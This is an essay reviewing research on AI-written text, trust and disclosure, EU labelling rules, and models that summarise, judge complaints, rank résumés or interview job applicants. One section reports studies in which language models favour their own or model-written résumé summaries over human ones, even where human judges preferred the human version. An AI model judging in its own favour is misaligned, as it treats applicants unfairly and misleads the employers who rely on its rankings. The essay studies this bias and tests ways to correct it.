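In 2019, Jakesch and colleagues used Airbnb host profiles to study how suspicion of AI writing affects trust. When people thought they were reading a mix of human-written and AI-written profiles, they trusted a host less if they believed AI had written the profile. They showed no such distrust when they thought the profiles were all written by humans or all written by AI.

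We would expect this if readers treat unaided writing as a signal. A host who uses AI to write a profile looks lazy if other hosts wrote their own, but not if they all used AI too. The penalty could therefore shrink as LLM-assisted text becomes normal, because readers would no longer learn anything from who wrote the text. That recovery in trust wouldn't mean the text had become more informative.

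Suspecting that a model wrote a text also distracts readers from its content. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reports that when machine-learning experts weren't sure who had written a research summary, they started looking for robotic phrasing and words such as "delve" instead of judging the science.

### The penalty for admitting it

In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people consistently trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. They ran 13 experiments, with over 5,000 participants in total (University of Arizona, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). The experiments covered work ranging from writing and analysis to art, done by people such as supervisors, subordinates and professors.

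According to a blog post by Datbot, a software vendor, investors' trust in an advertiser fell by 18% when they learned that AI had helped make the advertisement, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by 20%. The work was the same whether or not the use of AI was disclosed.

Schilke and Reimann trace the loss of trust to a feeling that using AI isn't a legitimate way to do the work. Trust still fell when the disclosure was worded differently or made compulsory. It fell less among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

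Disclosure can lower readers' trust without making them less informed. If people who use AI take less care on average, readers are right to trust them less. But the participants were judging identical work, so the experiments can't show whether their lower trust was more accurate. To find out, researchers would have to disclose real AI use in work whose quality they could measure, then check whether readers' judgements of that quality became more accurate.

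*LLM or Human?* found an exception to the penalty, in which disclosure raised the experts' trust in research summaries and their ratings of quality. Many of these experts believed that scientists should disclose AI use, so they may have taken disclosure as a sign of integrity. That fits Schilke and Reimann's explanation, because in such a community AI use is legitimate only if it is disclosed.

### Why writers stay silent

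Schilke and Reimann found that writers lose more trust when someone else exposes their AI use than when they admit it themselves. But if admission lowers trust by 20 points and exposure lowers it by 30, a writer who cares only about trust does better to stay silent unless the chance of exposure is above two-thirds. When most readers can barely do better than guessing whether a text is AI-written, that chance will usually be much lower. Cheap, accurate detectors could make exposure more likely, though a detector's result still isn't proof of AI use.

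When only some applicants disclose that they used a model, disclosure also hurts those who do. In the employer's pile, suppose 20 of the 50 applicants who used a model say so. The employer gives them a 40% chance of being suitable. Of the 80 unlabelled letters, 50 are unaided and 30 come from a model, so the employer gives each of those applicants 65%. Without any disclosure, everyone would have been given 60%, so the 20 have lowered their own chances and raised those of the 30 who kept quiet. If the people who disclose are also the ones who used the model most carefully, the employer has marked down the wrong applicants.

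Writers who didn't use a model would gain by proving it, since the Dutch recruiters valued good letters more when they knew no model had helped. But anyone can type "I wrote this myself", so the statement is weak evidence on its own.

### The EU's labelling duty

The EU has tried to solve this problem by requiring disclosure for some texts. According to the European Commission's *Article 50* page, the AI Act covers organisations and people who use AI professionally. They must disclose that they used AI to generate or manipulate text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". The duty does not apply to private individuals.

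In July 2026, the European Commission (2026) published guidelines on which texts this disclosure duty covers. They include a listed company's reports to investors and a weather institute's storm warning on social media. They exclude private correspondence, which leaves out cover letters and most complaints. They also exclude ordinary advertisements and product descriptions, and so probably job advertisements. The duty probably covers many press releases, since the guidelines treat economic, political and scientific developments as matters of public interest.

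Publishers don't have to label a text if someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has had control over it. The guidelines require the reviewer to know the subject and examine the substance, including the facts. A spell-check or a quick approval isn't enough. If AI makes a substantive change after the review, the exemption no longer applies. The public must also be able to find out who is responsible.

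The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. It covers text published since then, even if AI generated it earlier, according to William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. National authorities handle most enforcement.

The companies that make AI systems have a separate duty to mark their output so that software can recognise it. The grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December 2026 (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For text, the usual mark is a watermark, a faint statistical pattern in the model's choice of words. Uuk (2026) reports in *The Watermarking Era* that Anthropic has announced a watermark for future Claude models that readers can't see and that doesn't identify the user.

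About 190 organisations had signed the EU's voluntary code on marking and labelling by the end of July, according to Paul Weiss (2026). Companies that sign it as makers of AI systems must offer a way to detect their marks, in principle free of charge. From February 2027, a reader should be able to check a text without running each company's detector in turn.

But the code exempts text under 200 tokens, or about 150 words, because a watermark needs enough words to show a pattern. Most job posts in Wiles and Horton's experiment were shorter than that, and so was the average résumé in van Inwegen and colleagues' study. Many of the texts that strangers use to judge each other may therefore carry no watermark.

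### What a label can tell a reader

Readers can learn from a label that AI produced or changed a text, but not whether the text is true. Suppose a town council publishes two budget summaries, an AI-written one with the right figure and a human-written one with the wrong figure. Only the accurate summary might carry a label, and if the label made readers trust it less, they would be less informed about the budget.

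UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes its researchers' 2022 finding that people believed news less when they learned that AI had written it. Another study, cited in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), found, according to its title, that people doubt headlines with an AI label "even if true or human-made" because they assume that AI did everything. Such a label could mislead readers about a report in which staff gathered every fact, because they may assume that AI did that work too.

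The EU's exemption makes its label more useful, because publishers have to label text only when nobody qualified has checked it. A label can therefore warn readers that the facts may be unverified, which is usually more important than whether a person or a model wrote the text. The warning would be weaker if cautious publishers labelled everything. Some may label even properly reviewed text, because publishers who sign the code need documented procedures to claim the exemption.

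A missing label is much harder to interpret. A person may have written the text, a model may have written it and an editor checked it, or the publisher may have broken the law by omitting the label. The companies that supplied invented experts to British newspapers were already misleading readers, and such companies are unlikely to label their work honestly. A watermark detector could catch some of them, but it would also flag text that an editor had verified line by line.

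Readers would learn more from a statement of who supplied the facts and who checked them, such as "AI drafted this from our accounts, and our finance director checked every figure." A false statement would also be easier to punish than vague wording, because it makes a specific claim about who checked the facts. Publishers could put the statement in the second layer that readers can open on one of the three icons the Commission has designed for AI content.

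## When a language model also does the reading

Employers use language models to rank résumés, investors use them to summarise filings, and some public bodies use them to sort submissions. If a model can reduce a padded letter to its facts, making letters easier to write may do readers little harm. Models can often do this, but a summary can't restore the evidence of effort that a letter used to give. Models that choose between applicants can also rate prose like their own more highly. The best evidence that using AI to read leaves people better informed comes from job interviews in which the model collects facts missing from the application.

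### Expanding three facts and recovering them

Suppose a tenant types three facts into a language model: her boiler broke on 4 January, she has reported it twice, and she still has no heating. The model writes a full-page complaint, and the housing office's model reduces it to three bullet points for an official. The official learns the same thing they would have learned from the tenant's notes, and the padding wastes almost nobody's time.

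This works only if the tenant supplied the facts. If she had typed only "my heating is broken", the letter could have been just as long, but the summary would contain one fact.

The rewriting also has to preserve the facts. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, a November 2026 study of bank complaints, GPT-4o-mini rewrote complaints under instructions to preserve every fact. Two other models then checked the rewrites for changes that could affect the outcome. Claude Opus 5.5 found such changes in 3.3% of the rewrites and GPT-5.2 in 11.7%, but they often disagreed about which rewrites had them, so the true rate is uncertain. Dollar amounts differed in only 0.3%. Changes in certainty are harder to spot. If "I think they charged me twice" becomes "they charged me twice", a summary of the new version can't show that the writer was unsure.

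Finally, the writing model mustn't add facts of its own. If it falsely adds that the tenant's child fell ill from the cold, the summary will list four claims, with nothing to mark the false one. An official who knows that one claim in four is invented can give each only a 75% chance of being true.

When all three conditions hold, the tenant could skip both models and send her notes. She may hesitate because a bare list looks careless to an official who still expects a letter. An office could solve this by saying it prefers lists.

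### Why a summary can't restore a signal of effort

Let A be an applicant's ability, L the letter and S a summary that a model makes from the letter alone. Information theory sets a limit:

I(A; S) ≤ I(A; L),

where I is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. In the earlier example, a good letter stopped revealing anything about ability once everyone could write one in six minutes. Its summary reveals nothing about ability either, however capable the model. If one applicant worked for an hour and another for six minutes, and they sent equally good letters, the difference in effort isn't in the text for a model to find.

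A summary can also remove a signal that was still in the original text. Before ChatGPT, tailored letters on Freelancer.com predicted good work. A summary that listed only each applicant's skills and price would have hidden which applicants had thought about the job.

But the limit applies to what a text contains, and busy readers rarely take in all of it. Someone with two minutes for a long document may learn more from a good summary than from the opening paragraphs.

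### Summaries of company filings

Company filings are a good place to test this. In US quarterly reports, the section where managers discuss their results has a median length of 6,494 words, according to *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026). Reading that many words takes 27 minutes at 240 words a minute.

Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev provided early evidence that summaries help. For *Bloated Disclosures*, first posted in June 2023, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo summarise managers' discussions in annual reports and transcripts of conference calls. The summaries were much shorter and had a stronger tone, with good news sounding better and bad news sounding worse. The summaries also explained the share price's reaction better than the full documents did. Companies whose documents shrank most had less efficient share prices, and their investors were more unequally informed.

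We would expect removing boilerplate to produce the stronger tone. If a report has 90 neutral sentences and 10 with bad news, and the summary keeps five of each, the share of bad news rises from 10% to 50%. But a summary that matches the market's reaction only reproduces what investors had already worked out, so the match doesn't show that reading the summary would lead to better decisions. The model may also have been trained on text about how the company fared after the report came out, which would make it look better at picking out important information than it is.

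Nikolaev withdrew the paper from arXiv in October 2025. The withdrawal alone doesn't show that the results were wrong, but they need repeating with newer models.

*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) measures how summaries affect forecasts, which are closer to decisions. A model reads either a full disclosure or a summary of it, then estimates the chances that the share will lose more than 5% over the next quarter, gain more than 5%, or do neither. The model is told not to use anything else it knows about the company. If the summary leads to a different forecast, summarizing has changed the news. For example, a summary might keep an 8% rise in sales but drop a warning that the biggest customer may leave.

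Companies may also change what they disclose if they expect AI to read it. Bertomeu's *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* models investors whose AI tools sometimes invent information. These investors trust genuine disclosures less, so companies gain less by making them. Investors are also less likely to notice when a company withholds bad news, because their AI tools may invent the missing figure. The model predicts that companies will disclose less, and Bertomeu reports that companies' behaviour after ChatGPT's launch was consistent with this.

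Ani Huang of the Center On Executive Compensation, an employers' group, suggests that companies could publish the essentials for people and tagged data for machines. This would be like the tenant sending her notes.

### How far wording sways a model that decides complaints

Some models that read text also make decisions based on it. People who use a language model to write complaints to the CFPB seem to get relief more often, so it matters whether their wording would affect the decisions of a model handling those complaints.

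*Same Facts, Different Remedy* tests this with 1,000 real complaints from the CFPB's database. Two models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, to sound like people of different ages, education levels, social status and places of residence. Three AI systems, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev, then chose between no action, a remedy without money and a payment. Jev gives a probability for each remedy. For 200 of the complaints, the study also changed the facts while trying to keep the style the same. One edit added a documented bank error that had cost the customer money, and another made the problem the customer's own mistake.

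| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-mini | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that two styles of one complaint get different decisions on payment | 3.8% | 6.3% | 2.6–3.3% |
| Complaints where the 36 styles don't all get the same decision on payment | 14.6% | 22.9% | 10.0–12.6% |
| Effect of the facts, as a multiple of the largest average gap between groups of styles | 49 | 387 | 75 |

The systems' payment rates were slightly higher for complaints whose writers sounded older, better educated or higher in status, but no gap was larger than half a percentage point.

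The multiples in the last row understate the importance of wording. They compare group averages, which hide cases where a style helps one customer and hurts another. The fact edits were also about as large as they could be, since they reversed who was to blame. Individual decisions give a better comparison. GPT-4o-mini's payment rate differed by 91.5 percentage points between the two fact edits, while a change of style altered its decision in 3.8% of pairs. By this rough measure, facts mattered about 24 times as much as wording. Some of the 3.8% may be chance, because when GPT-4o-mini judged identical texts again, it chose a different remedy for 2.8% of them.

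Multiplying every dollar amount by ten, a less drastic edit, had a much smaller effect. The two GPT models awarded payments 6 to 12 points more often.

Rewording seems to affect these systems less than it affected the people who rated ChatGPT's rewrites in the experiments by Shin and colleagues. But ChatGPT's rewrites were meant to improve the complaints, while the rewrites given to these systems imitated different kinds of people. Deliberately persuasive rewrites might affect the models more.

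The study also offers some evidence that writing tools can make decisions fairer. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote every complaint in one plain style before deciding, its education gap fell by 94% and its status gap by 87%, and it still responded to the facts almost as strongly. Something similar might happen if every customer used the same model to write. However, the plain style reversed two of Jev's gaps, and it didn't clearly make decisions about individual complaints more consistent. The CFPB's records don't show which customers deserved a payment, so the study can't show whether the decisions were right.

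### Models that prefer their own résumés

Wording matters far more when it is the main difference. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common. They had models write a new opening summary for each résumé, using the rest of its text. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one and picked the one it judged stronger.

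GPT-4o picked its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%, a gap of 82 percentage points. The gaps for the five largest models ranged from 67 to 82 points, after adjusting for features such as length, tone and vocabulary. These adjustments may miss real differences in quality, but three of the models also chose their own summaries even in pairs where human judges had preferred the human one.

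Part of this apparent self-preference may be a general preference for model-written text, since GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. An applicant would then benefit from using almost any model, without having to guess which one the employer uses.

Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting. They put five people's résumés in a pool twice, once with the human summary and once with the model's, and had the model choose four of the ten. Across 24 occupations, the versions with the model's summary were 23 to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. It was much smaller than in the direct comparisons, presumably because the five people's résumés also differed in substance.

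Even so, an employer learns less from such a ranking, especially if weak applicants use models more than able ones do.

The researchers tried two corrections. In the first, they told the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the summary. In the second, they combined its vote with those of two much smaller models, which had little or no such bias. The last row of the table shows the calculated result of replacing the small models' votes with two coin tosses.

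| Gap in favour of the model's own summary, in percentage points | GPT-4o | LLaMA 3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 82 | 79 | 72 |
| Instruction to ignore the source | 61 | 30 | 60 |
| Majority vote with two small models | 30 | 23 | 29 |
| Majority vote with two coin tosses | 41 | 40 | 36 |

Voting looks like the better correction, but coin tosses would remove most of the same bias by making the choice more random. An employer who adopted voting might get a ranking that was fairer but worse at finding good applicants. Xu and colleagues measured the bias that remained, but not how accurately the panel separated strong résumés from weak ones.

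All the models in this test date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models are much better at recognising AI text. That could strengthen the bias, if the bias depends on recognition, or help a model follow an instruction to disregard the source.

### Checking claims and asking questions

Besides shortening or scoring a text, a model can check some of its claims. For example, if a customer complains that her bank charged the same fee twice, a model with access to her account can check whether it did.

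When no record exists to check a claim against, the model can generate follow-up questions for the applicant. Someone who really spent six years repairing pumps can easily say what usually failed and how they fixed it, while someone who made up the job has to make up the answer too. The answer can therefore serve as a signal in Spence's sense. The limit on summaries doesn't apply to it, because it adds information that wasn't in the original text.

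*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) is the strongest test of whether this helps employers. The researchers worked with micro1, a recruitment platform that employs two of them. Micro1's AI interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes, adapts its questions to their answers and rates their skills.

In one experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed the interview. For half of the applicants, recruiters used only résumés to choose a shortlist. For the rest, they also used the AI's report. A hiring manager who didn't know about the two groups then interviewed everyone on the shortlists. The manager passed 46% of those chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it. With only 140 people shortlisted, the true difference could be from almost nothing to more than 30 points. A second experiment, with 34,493 applicants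 for one junior job, found a similar difference of 20 points, but it compared only 70 finalists, and the difference could be due to chance.

The reports helped partly by exposing false claims. In the second experiment, 21% of the people who completed the interview had listed at least one required skill that they couldn't demonstrate at all, and 7.5% couldn't demonstrate any of the three. An independent developer who reviewed 60 of the interviews agreed with 96% of the AI's judgements and was stricter on the rest. Résumés couldn't sort applicants this way, because in both groups more applicants had a perfect score for matching the job's keywords than there were places on the shortlist.

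Aka and colleagues also used past data to predict who would pass the final interview, and measured how often the prediction ranked someone who passed higher than someone who failed. Adding the AI's report raised this share from 62% to 79% for junior jobs and from 78% to 86% for other jobs. Newcomers, who lose most when employers stop trusting letters, may therefore gain most from being able to show what they know. But the researchers had no data on how well anyone did the job afterwards.

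### AI and human interviewers

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to a human interviewer, an AI voice interviewer or a choice of the two, then followed those who were hired into the job. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, and they offered jobs to 9.73% of applicants in the AI group and 8.70% in the human group.

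The additional offers don't seem to reflect lower standards. Lower standards should have produced hires who were less likely to stay, but people who accepted an offer after an AI interview were 6% more likely to still be in the job a month later. Jabarian and Henkel add in a September 2026 revision that the hired workers were no less productive. The AI also covered the required topics slightly more reliably, with 42% of its interviews counting as comprehensive, compared with 39% of those by humans.

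After an AI interview, the recruiters relied less on interview scores and more on a language test, so the interview may not explain all of the gain. They also took about twice as long to review the AI interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that Jabarian, who became an unpaid adviser to the recruitment firm after the study, thinks voice AI currently suits structured jobs with many applicants. The result comes from one provider, one labour market and one type of job, which limits how widely it applies, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026).

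### Who completes the interview

An interview takes applicants time, so it can restore a signal of effort that a summary can't. Only a quarter of the applicants whom Aka and colleagues invited to interview in their second experiment completed the interview. Five months later, 21% of those who had completed it and failed reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16% of those who never completed it. Completing the interview seems to show that someone is seriously looking for work, which is part of what a careful cover letter used to show. It is a poor indicator of ability, because applicants with a higher predicted chance of passing were about as likely to finish as those with a lower one.

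Applicants pay for this signal. By the researchers' estimate, they spent about 53 hours on interviews for every hour that recruiters saved.

The requirement may also drive away people employers want. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants for US technology jobs to different kinds of interview in 2024. Compared with no interview, recording answers to set questions with no interviewer present cut the number of applicants who continued by 53%, and a live online interview with a person cut it by 20%. The recorded format put off many of the best-qualified applicants, and women more than men. A survey experiment suggested that people found the recorded format less fair and expected more competition.

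Among applicants who completed an interview, a commercial AI tool's scores predicted who would have a job, and how senior it would be, at least twice as well as human recruiters' scores did. Avery and colleagues found that recruiters let the first answer influence their view of the rest and that their scores varied with the time of day. However, most Fortune 100 companies use the same tool, so its scores may also have predicted better because some applicants were hired by employers whose own copy scored them highly.

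Applicants can also use a model to answer an interviewer's questions. Aka and colleagues' platform checks for cheating and gives each interview a proctoring score, but they don't report how much cheating it misses. If applicants can read out a chatbot's answers without getting caught, a good interview will become as easy to produce as a good letter.
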